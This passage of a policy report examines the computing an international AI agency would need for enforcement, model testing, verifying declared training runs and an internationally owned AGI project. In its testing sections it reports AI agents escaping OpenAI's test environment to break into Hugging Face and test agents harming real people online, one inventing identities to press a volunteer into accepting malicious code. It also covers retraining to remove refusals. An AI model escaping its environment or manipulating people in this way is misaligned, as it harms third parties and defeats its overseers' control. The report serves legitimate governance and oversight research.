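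A government could miss the decisive project, making its threat useless, or bomb an ordinary data centre and start a war between nuclear powers for nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want rivals to agree on the steps of escalation and to consider inspections that would prevent false alarms. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors, so inspection is a job for an agency even if states do all the enforcing. Most countries could not make such threats and would depend on the judgement of the few that could.

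### The case for leaving action to states

The better arguments for leaving enforcement to states concern legitimacy more than effectiveness. Governments answer to courts and, in democracies, to voters. Anthropic, for example, had already filed two lawsuits over its earlier treatment by the US government. An international agency usually has immunity from national courts, and voters cannot remove its director. The consultants of 1946 saw this problem and suggested that a UN body supervise the Authority much as congressional committees supervise American departments, through budgets and investigations. But the accountability of states is also limited, since the foreign customers who lost access in June have no vote in American elections.

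Speed is a weaker argument for relying on a single government than it looks. One government can certainly act faster than 20 can agree, and the Baruch talks lasted more than three years. But the proper comparison is with an agency that has a standing power, which could act as quickly as a national ministry if states allowed it to, which they might not.

That makes consent the most serious of the three. The United States insisted on a veto when it helped to write the UN Charter in 1945, because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into action without American agreement. A year later Baruch asked the other powers to give up the same protection in atomic matters. He argued that every treaty limits sovereignty and that states accept the limit freely when they sign. This is a fair point, but a state that consented once may change its mind when the penalty falls on it or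 on an ally. It can leave the treaty, or stay and do nothing. The agency's *a* can then be much lower in practice than it is on paper.

One compromise would be for the agency to decide whether a violation had happened, and for the treaty to oblige states to respond in ways they had agreed in advance, such as stopping chip sales. Governments would keep control of the force and the money but would have less freedom to ignore violations. In the first row of the table, a commitment that raised *a* from 0.3 to 0.6 would make cheating unprofitable even without better detection. But the agency would have to establish the facts without relying on the accuser or the accused. In June a company raised the alarm, and one government both judged the evidence and imposed the restriction.

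## Computers for testing AI models

To settle a dispute like the one in June, an agency would have to run the disputed model itself or watch someone else run it. The amount of computing needed depends on how thoroughly the testers examine the model, and recent results suggest that many testers have been stopping too early.

### What testers do with compute

Most testing involves giving a model the same dangerous task repeatedly, because models are inconsistent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated company network called Cooling Tower, and the model succeeded in three. If its true success rate is 30 per cent, a single attempt has a 70 per cent chance of failing, and the tester might conclude that the model can't do the task. The chance that every attempt fails falls to about 17 per cent with five attempts (0.7⁵) and about 3 per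 cent with ten.

Testers also have to decide how long an agent may work, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 per cent chance of finishing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours. The tokens needed grow roughly in line with human working time: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. AISI has found this pattern only in hacking and software engineering, and extra tokens made no difference on a set of medical questions. Where the pattern holds, an agent may score low only because the tester stopped it too soon.

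A third kind of test changes the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training can undo much of that. An evaluator may retrain a copy to see what someone who stole the weights could make it do. Retraining takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes for every weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on need perhaps a tenth of that memory.

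| Test | Access to the model | Chips the tester must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tasks and long agent runs | Remote, with safety filters off | None for the model, only ordinary servers for the simulated networks |
| Tasks in which the agent trains small models of its own | Remote | A few to a few dozen |
| Retraining a model of a trillion numbers | The weights, or a developer who retrains on request | About 20 to 200 if the tester holds the weights |

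The tests in the first row need more than an ordinary customer's account, because the developer's filters would block many of the tasks. AISI's arrangements with developers let it switch those filters off. In the second row, the tester needs chips even if the model runs elsewhere. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test in which an agent enters 75 data-science competitions and uses 1,800 hours of chip time in one pass. The developer can do the retraining in the third row for the tester, but it then learns exactly what the tester was trying to bring out.

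### What testing costs and what public testers have

A single run is cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, put the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10, and the most expensive below $60. AISI's July analysis covered 78 hacking tasks. Running each task five times, for 390 runs in total, would cost about $3,900 per model at $10 a run.

Testing models on tasks that take a person a week is more expensive. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* cites an AISI paper in which a 100-million-token run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, and adds that Mythos costs five times as much per token. At that rate, a billion-token run on Mythos would cost about $4,000, and 390 such runs about $1.6 million. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, makes a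 good case for paying for such tests. A new ability is expensive to demonstrate at first but soon becomes cheap, so a costly test shows governments early what ordinary users will be able to do.

AISI can afford this. It received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. AISI is the world's best-funded public tester, but it borrows large national computers for its own experiments. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the technology ministry, DSIT, guaranteed it dedicated access to public computing. The largest machine in the first phase of that programme is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,444 advanced chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). AISI has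 used it to study how attackers can corrupt training data.

AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISSI (until recently CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A temporary loan brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. About $6 million of that would pay for compute, which IFP sets at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, and most of the rest would pay for staff. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress for $28 million for 2027.

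### Seeing only what companies show

One argument for giving an agency its own test machines is that outside testers depend on AI companies, which can limit their access or stop working with them. A company that hosts the tests can also see the tasks, and could train its next model to do well on them without making it any safer. If the agency ran the tests on its own machines, it could keep the tasks secret and choose how long to run the tests.

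Still, tests that companies allow voluntarily have found weaknesses in their models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable all list several that AISI discovered. When companies host the tests, the weights also stay on their current machines, whose operators know how to run them.

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could see more than an agency with a copy of the finished model, because they could also observe models that the company is still developing or uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so an agency that tested only models submitted for release could have missed the danger. Evaluators on site could also record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change,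 and later check that the company released the model they had tested.

Both arrangements fail if the company can refuse testing, and owning chips would not prevent that. A company that withholds a model from visiting evaluators can also refuse to send its weights to the agency. Keeping the test tasks secret is a better reason for separate machines, but an international agency would have trouble getting the most sensitive tasks. IFP expects American tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to rely on departments with specialised expertise, and governments would hesitate to share such tests with an agency whose staff came from rival countries.

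### Results that other countries can trust

Most countries have no testing institute. The Call of September 2026 asked for trusted evaluation in every region, and the cheapest way to provide it would be for the existing institutes to share their results. According to Hugging Face's article, developers, academics, auditors and journalists all pay to repeat much the same tests, because few of them publish detailed records that others could build on. Britain and the United States already have a memorandum on sharing research and testing.

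However, an institute can share only what its government allows. In June, White House officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre had not resumed publishing by November. AISI is more open, but the British government said in July that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. A country in a dispute with Britain might reasonably wonder whether AISI would publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister.

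An international agency with a duty to publish would help here, and it would need very little compute. It could repeat one in ten of a national institute's test runs. For the 390 hacking runs, that means 39 runs, which would cost about $400 in total, or roughly $160,000 if each run used a billion tokens at Mythos prices. If the results agreed, other governments would have a reason to trust the institute's other results. The agency would need access to the same model with the same filters off, but it could run the tests remotely.

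### Britain loses early access

The third premise is that governments can easily cut off one another's testers, as Britain found in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

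Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official as explaining that this was "because they're American companies". No legal order was published to back the request, but the US government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

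Washington reversed the policy in October. On the 12th, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI may not have lost access to much, since ministers never confirmed that it had lost any model other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not promise that the access would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

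The episode proves, as is often said, that testers need independence, but it is poor evidence that they need computers. AISI had money, staff and a claim on one of Europe's larger AI machines, but it lacked access to the model. An agency with a large data centre in Geneva would have had the same problem unless a treaty obliged the United States to let it test American models, and the United States could have broken such a treaty.

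Its own computers would have helped the agency in two narrower ways. It could have kept testing any model whose weights it already held, such as the previous version of Mythos. It could also have tested any model with published weights without asking anyone's permission. The second advantage is substantial because nobody can recall weights once they are published. But the agency could use rented computers for those tests, since published weights don't need protection from theft.

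### One building with everyone's models

An agency that collected the secret weights of every developer's latest model would be the most attractive target in the industry, since a single break-in could yield all of them. Each developer would have to trust the agency's security as much as its own. The agency's staff would come from many countries, some of which would like to have the models. Retraining a model adds to the risk, because it can leave the agency with a copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

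The agency could greatly reduce the risk of theft by deleting each model after testing it. Storing ten models all year creates ten model-years of exposure. Holding each for only two weeks would reduce the total to 20 model-weeks, or about 0.4 model-years, and a thief would usually find one model at most. Testing in a sealed room at the developer's own site would avoid the extra copy.

Testing carries risks besides theft. In July, AISI discovered that some agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. One agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and it had no live monitoring designed for the test. It stopped the runs within about an hour of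 the alert and found no resulting harm. An agency would face this risk even if it tested remotely and never held any weights, because its agents would still act through its test environment.

### How many chips, and whose

A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a billion-token run takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 390 runs take about 8 × 10²², or about 0.25 per cent of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run described earlier. Chips are less efficient when running a model than when training one. If they reach 10 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 390 runs would occupy about 300 chips for a month.

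An agency that tested ten models a year in four areas of danger, with a set of this size for each, would need about 1,000 chips running all year. At Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour per chip, that would cost about $22 million. If each run used 50 million tokens, the agency would need only about 50 chips, although fully retraining a large model would still take 200 for a short time. These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, since models differ in size and much of an agent's token count is text it rereads with little computation. Even 1,000 chips would be less than a fifth of the number in Isambard-AI. They would also be too few to make the agency a frontier developer, because that training run would take about 900 days on them.

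The agency can do most of its testing on developers' machines or rented ones. It has good reason to own perhaps 200 chips, in a building it controls, for retraining models and for tasks it must keep secret from developers. A right to test every frontier model before release would be far more useful than owning chips. If negotiators could get only one, they should choose that right, because the agency could rent chips afterwards.

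## Computers for checking what others have run

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not how the developer trained it or whether the same chips also trained another model that nobody declared. If two rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know what the other's data centres had computed. The records that would show this contain model weights, training data and customers' conversations, which no government would willingly show a rival. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to verify a declaration without revealing this information.

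Most designs follow the same steps. The developer keeps detailed records of its chips' work, including the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's weights. As the work proceeds, the checkers receive a fingerprint of each record. Nobody can reconstruct a record from its fingerprint, but if the developer later changes the record, the two will no longer match. The checkers then pick some fingerprints at random, and the developer feeds the matching records into a cluster that all parties trust. The cluster repeats the computation, compares the results, tests whether the work obeyed the rules, and outputs little more than a yes or a no. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces the idea of a neutral cluster to Yonadav Shavit, who proposed it in 2023 because purely mathematical proofs were too slow for work on this scale.

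*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, divides the task into checking four claims: that the declared work happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheater will attack whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. A trusted cluster helps with only the first two claims. Finding undeclared work in a known data centre requires instruments on site. Finding a hidden data centre depends mostly on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Even a perfect trusted cluster would be little use against a state with thousands of chips that nobody knew about.

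### Six layers

Baker's group describe six largely independent layers of checking. They think each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that the six together would compensate for one another's failures.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip signs a record of its own work | Rivals may distrust the chip's maker, and hardware flaws are hard to repair |
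| Network taps | Devices on the cables record or fingerprint the data that passes | Tapping the links between individual chips would need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Instruments measure signs such as power use, and a trusted cluster repeats parts of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations with protection and perhaps a reward | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
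| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's projects | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The last three layers need no new hardware and could start soonest. Large AI projects involve so many people that they are hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. But as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a project, and these layers will weaken. An international agency would also be poorly placed to spy. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services.

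Security features inside the chips would allow the closest monitoring of the work, but the same chip would then both do the work and verify it. If the features turned out to be flawed, the owner might have to replace the chips, and Baker's group estimated that replacing four million would cost $120 billion. This is the main reason many researchers prefer separate devices that can be added to existing data centres.

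### Taps and sensors

The most developed tap design is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). The device would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and send the checking side a fingerprint of everything that passed. The two sides never have to trust the same processor. A passive glass splitter gives each side a copy of the same light signal, so the developer can recompute every fingerprint and confirm that the device is sending nothing else. Where the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute and neither can control the result.

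The design had not been built when it was published in June 2026, although its designers expected a demonstration to take a small team of engineers only a few months. A tap on the outer cables makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Taps between the machines would reveal more, but according to Baker and colleagues each could fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so they would have to record only a sample of the traffic.

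Sensors look for undeclared work directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports an experiment with a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson trained a detector on permitted work, which here meant answering requests and idling, and had it flag anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Two earlier experiments described in the paper used detectors trained on examples of forbidden work. They reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy but did much worse on some disguises missing from the examples.

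Kimpson's result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-weight model. At the same false-alarm rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the system would have to combine many signals before anyone investigated. The detector also learns from a recording of permitted work. If that recording is incomplete or dishonest, the detector may miss training without any sign of a fault. Someone both sides trust therefore has to supervise the recording, which requires people more than computers.

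Sensors could also help checkers compare the work a developer declared with the work its chips could have done. But chips in ordinary use run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their top speed. Baker and colleagues therefore think this method suits agreements under which a small share of undeclared work does little harm. Better training methods will make that share more dangerous over time.

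### Re-running part of the work

To check a training run, the trusted cluster loads a saved snapshot, trains it with the declared code and data up to the next snapshot, and compares the result with the developer's. Repeating the whole run would need as much compute as the original, so the checkers pick segments at random.

Suppose that a log has 1,000 segments, that 2 per cent of them are false, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. The chance of catching at least one false segment by re-running *n* random segments is then about 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18 per cent for 10 segments and 87 per cent for 100. In the earlier deterrence example, with a loss of 40 and a 0.3 chance that anyone acts, re-running 100 segments instead of 10 would raise a cheater's expected loss from about 2 to 10.4, just above the gain of 10.

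Those 100 segments are a tenth of the run. If the run took 10²⁶ FLOP, the cluster has to repeat 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 290 days and one of 10,000 about 29 days. An answer after 290 days would come too late if the treaty was meant to stop a model before anyone used it.

One way to reduce the computing needed is for the developer to save snapshots more often, because the chance of detection depends on how many segments the cluster repeats, not on how long they are. If the same log had 10,000 segments, 100 of them would be 1 per cent of the run, and 1,000 chips could repeat them in 29 days. This would require more storage. A snapshot of a trillion-weight model can take up to 16 terabytes, so 10,000 of them could take up to 160,000 terabytes.

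The checkers could also ignore small violations. Two per cent of this run is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. To hide a run at that threshold, a state would have to falsify 10 per cent of the log. Checking ten random segments would then detect the falsification with a probability of 65 per cent, and checking 44 would detect it with a probability of 99 per cent.

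Training runs in 2026 are probably much larger than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely publish the figure, but Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. If 200,000 chips worked at the same useful speed for 90 days, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating a tenth of that would occupy a cluster of 10,000 chips for 180 days, and repeating a hundredth would take 18 days. A trusted cluster for checking runs of this size would be a large data centre unless the repeated segments were very short.

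Checking how a developer *uses* a finished model takes far less computing power. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, however many records there are. If the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a reply of 5,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At the low efficiency assumed earlier for running models, repeating 3,200 such replies would take about nine chip-hours in total, divided among the dozen or more chips needed to hold a large model.

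In both kinds of check, an honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how the work is divided. Allowing for these differences makes the check less strict. This problem is unsolved, although recent software can produce identical results under fixed conditions, at least when running a finished model. For training, even a match shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result but does not quite prove that the developer took those steps, and researchers do not yet have a complete set of tests for fabricated records.

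### Pilots and prototypes

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more doubtful about trusted clusters than Baker's group. They called computing infrastructure that rivals both trust "a tall order" and expected most of the methods they surveyed to need years of research. They put more weight on physical access. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, and the two sides could limit the cables connecting groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but an outside link that could send text to users and was too slow for joining a large training run. These measures would need no trusted cluster or access to code, but they could not show what data a developer had trained on or whether a model obeyed more detailed rules.

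*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, is more hopeful. It describes one scheme that uses simple monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, and says this kind of verification is possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". But only three of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include re-running declared work, while seven include on-site inspectors.

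By late 2026, some of the equipment had reached the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* a pilot it is building to re-run AI work, with network taps on one rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a harsher test, which it describes in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It is fitting monitoring devices to 16 H100 chips in a government-funded research institute, whose own specialists will try to defeat them over 18 months. Lucid will not see the attack plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The company says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

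Lucid Computing also reports Amodo's grades for the whole field. The mathematics of re-running has advanced well, but the security of the machines that would do it, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites are all "not on track". At the time, nobody had begun attacking a re-running system to find its weaknesses. Researchers largely agree on what to build. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that most researchers at a workshop in Berkeley settled on devices that can be added to existing data centres, plus a cluster whose output is tightly limited. The field lacks a complete system that has survived a determined attack.

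A lack of funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of devices in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based methods in 2025. Together, these sums are a fraction of what Britain spends each year on its testing institute.

### Inspectors instead of computers

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that none of this has to come first. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read code, messages and records of chip use. They could question employees and follow up anything odd, possibly using AI systems to search the logs. The inspectors would see many trade secrets, but the article argues that rival states can already steal most of these.

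An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, pointing out that people remember what they see, while engineers can write code that stores and transmits only the agreed result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a version of this with AISI and Anthropic, but the demonstration involved a willing company, not a hostile government.

Inspectors could start sooner and may be the only option in a crisis. But the inspectors in this plan would rely heavily on monitoring systems run by the companies, which is a weakness if the host government is helping a company to cheat. States would also have to let the inspectors in, and the record on that is mixed (see "The right to inspect"). A trusted cluster is worth its cost mainly if states would refuse any check that exposes their secrets, which seems likely for AI with military uses.

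### Whose cluster?

The simplest arrangement would be one large cluster that the agency owned and ran on neutral ground. Baker and colleagues think that a state under inspection may find it easier to trust the good faith of a third party than that of a rival. But the agency would have to buy its chips from one of a handful of manufacturers, and a government that distrusted the manufacturer, or the country it was in, would also distrust the agency's results. It might also suspect the agency's staff. And every developer would have to send its records to the same building, which would create the target for thieves described in the last section.

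Joint ownership by the rivals doesn't solve the problem with chips either. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026), Cankaya advised researchers to largely give up on building a powerful chip that two hostile states both trust. Nuclear arms-control specialists tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Experiments have shown that a manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would probably miss.

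Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes putting at least three small clusters side by side in the developer's own data centre. The developer's side trusts one, the checking side another, and a third party the last. The clusters contain different hardware from different suppliers and run different software. All three receive the same records, repeat the same work and compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the sealed area unless the verdicts match. The records never leave the site. Each party can use fast chips that it doesn't trust, provided that a small, simple computer gives them the task without the developer's declared answer. A tampered chip would then have no answer to copy, and could pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

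Under this arrangement, each rival would keep a machine on the other's territory. An American cluster in a Chinese data centre would probably need an export licence, but for very few chips, since Cankaya thinks the whole installation could be as small as three server racks. That is enough to check how developers use their models, but much too small for the training example above. If each rack held 70 chips, repeating one thousandth of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 41 days, and the other two racks would not shorten this because they do the same work. Checking large training runs would need either three much bigger clusters or very short segments.

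Requiring unanimity also lets the accused state block any verdict against itself, because it supplies one of the three clusters. In Cankaya's design a disagreement leads to an investigation, so blocking has consequences, but he leaves open how the investigation would work. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit, and each rival will favour its own explanation. Letting two of the three clusters decide would remove the accused state's veto, but it would give the third party the deciding vote whenever the rivals disagreed.

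An international agency would be well suited to the role of third party. It would own one modest cluster at each site, guard it, supervise the sensors' reference recordings and investigate mismatches. For a treaty between only the United States and China, a neutral country acceptable to both could do the same, and IFP recommends that existing national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. The agency becomes more useful as more states join, because twenty governments cannot each install a rack in every large data centre, and most of them have no chip industry to supply one. Through the agency they could share a cluster, choose its suppliers together and have a say in verdicts that the two largest powers would otherwise reach alone.

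## Computers for building advanced AI under international ownership

An agency that only tests and checks AI leaves companies and states to build it. Some people think this is not enough and want an international body to train frontier models itself. An exclusive project would also require everyone else to stop training such models.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for letting only one, internationally owned project build advanced AI rests on four claims. The first is that developers take less care when they race one another, and the second is that having only one developer would end the race. The third is that states can keep others out because training a frontier model takes so many chips. The fourth is that if many countries own the project together, none of them can use it to dominate the rest. The case needs all four claims to be true, because the race would continue if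 outsiders could still build advanced AI, and a monopoly may be worse than the race if one country controls it.

Racing probably makes developers careless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that building very capable AI is faster and easier for a developer that ignores safety. A race therefore shortens the time for safety research, draws money away from it and encourages secrecy. The number of developers also matters, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. If each of ten developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

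Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition also gives developers reasons to examine one another's models, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust. Governments could regulate several developers instead of merging them. These are fair points about models on sale, but rivals cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally.

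Whether a single project would end the race to build advanced AI depends on which countries take part in it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warned that merging Western projects could prompt China to merge its own, speed up and try harder to steal model weights. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, a Western monopoly might cause the race it was supposed to prevent. A project that included both the United States and China would avoid this problem but be much harder to agree on.

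Keeping others out gets harder as training methods improve. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let outsiders build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and better methods halve that requirement every year. After five years it would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 chips could perform in 90 days under the assumptions used earlier. If the requirement fell threefold a year, it would reach that level in a little over three years. The project could keep lowering the legal limit, but each reduction would put more ordinary data centres under the ban. An exclusive project therefore delays outsiders, and its value depends on what it does during the delay.

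Joint ownership matters most if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, quickly leads to much stronger AI. The first project to build AGI might then determine what happens next for the whole world, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. Shared ownership is supposed to make that tolerable. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single member. The members would then need some way to control the project, which owning a share of it does not provide (see "The danger of concentrated power").

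### MAGIC: one lawful laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the simplest version of the exclusive project, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training. Someone therefore has to monitor training and be ready to stop it, which they think requires a single facility and a ban everywhere else.

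The ban would apply to training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse such runs and would check one another's enforcement. The companies already measure customers' use for billing, so the proposal assumes that states would need no new domestic monitoring system. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would remain legal.

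MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the strongest on the market at the time, rather than the largest they could build. They would try to design equally capable models that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, and they could go to prison for leaking secrets. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

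Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that compute may become a poor measure of a model's ability, that safer designs may take longer to arrive and be less capable, and that a single laboratory may have fewer ideas than many. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be a compromise. They also recognize that admitting every country conflicts with keeping secrets, so they would let every country join the ban but restrict who can enter the laboratory. They do not discuss whether the ban is politically feasible or what laws would be needed to enforce it, and their proposal has no voting rules or budget.

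In that version, states enforce the ban. *Taking control* (2023), a second version of the proposal, also gives MAGIC itself the job of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. This is a large difference, because the laboratory with the world's strongest AI would decide whether its competitors had broken the ban, enforce the ban against them, and have an interest in the outcome.

### Intelsat for AGI: members and money

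William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has filled in many of the details missing from MAGIC. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains his proposal and a draft treaty in plain English. He bases the proposal on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 that owned and operated communications satellites. An American company initially held 61 per cent of Intelsat.

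"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the world's chip industry depends on their companies. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. China, other countries and very large companies could buy stakes.

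Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, somewhat more than the 200,000-chip training run described in the last section. The organisation could change this limit. Anyone it approved would have to accept oversight to show that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The monopoly would therefore cover the most dangerous work but still allow others to train some large models.

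| Shareholder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population | Not clearly stated for countries that have not joined |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Countries that stayed out but kept to the training limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would get part of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The organisation would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

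One or more existing companies would do the technical work under contract. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause for months at the dangerous moments. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over it. This is risky because the faster progress comes first, and the pause depends on a later decision by people who may fear losing their lead. MAGIC instead accepts slower progress.

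MacAskill also argues in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* that earlier proposals, including his own, neglected the choice of which abilities to develop first. An international project could speed up helpful abilities and hold back dangerous ones. This would be easier for a monopoly than for a company with competitors, though someone would still have to decide which abilities are helpful and which are dangerous.

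### Who would decide?

The United States could take ordinary decisions alone, because it would have 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values and goals the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and enforcing the treaty.

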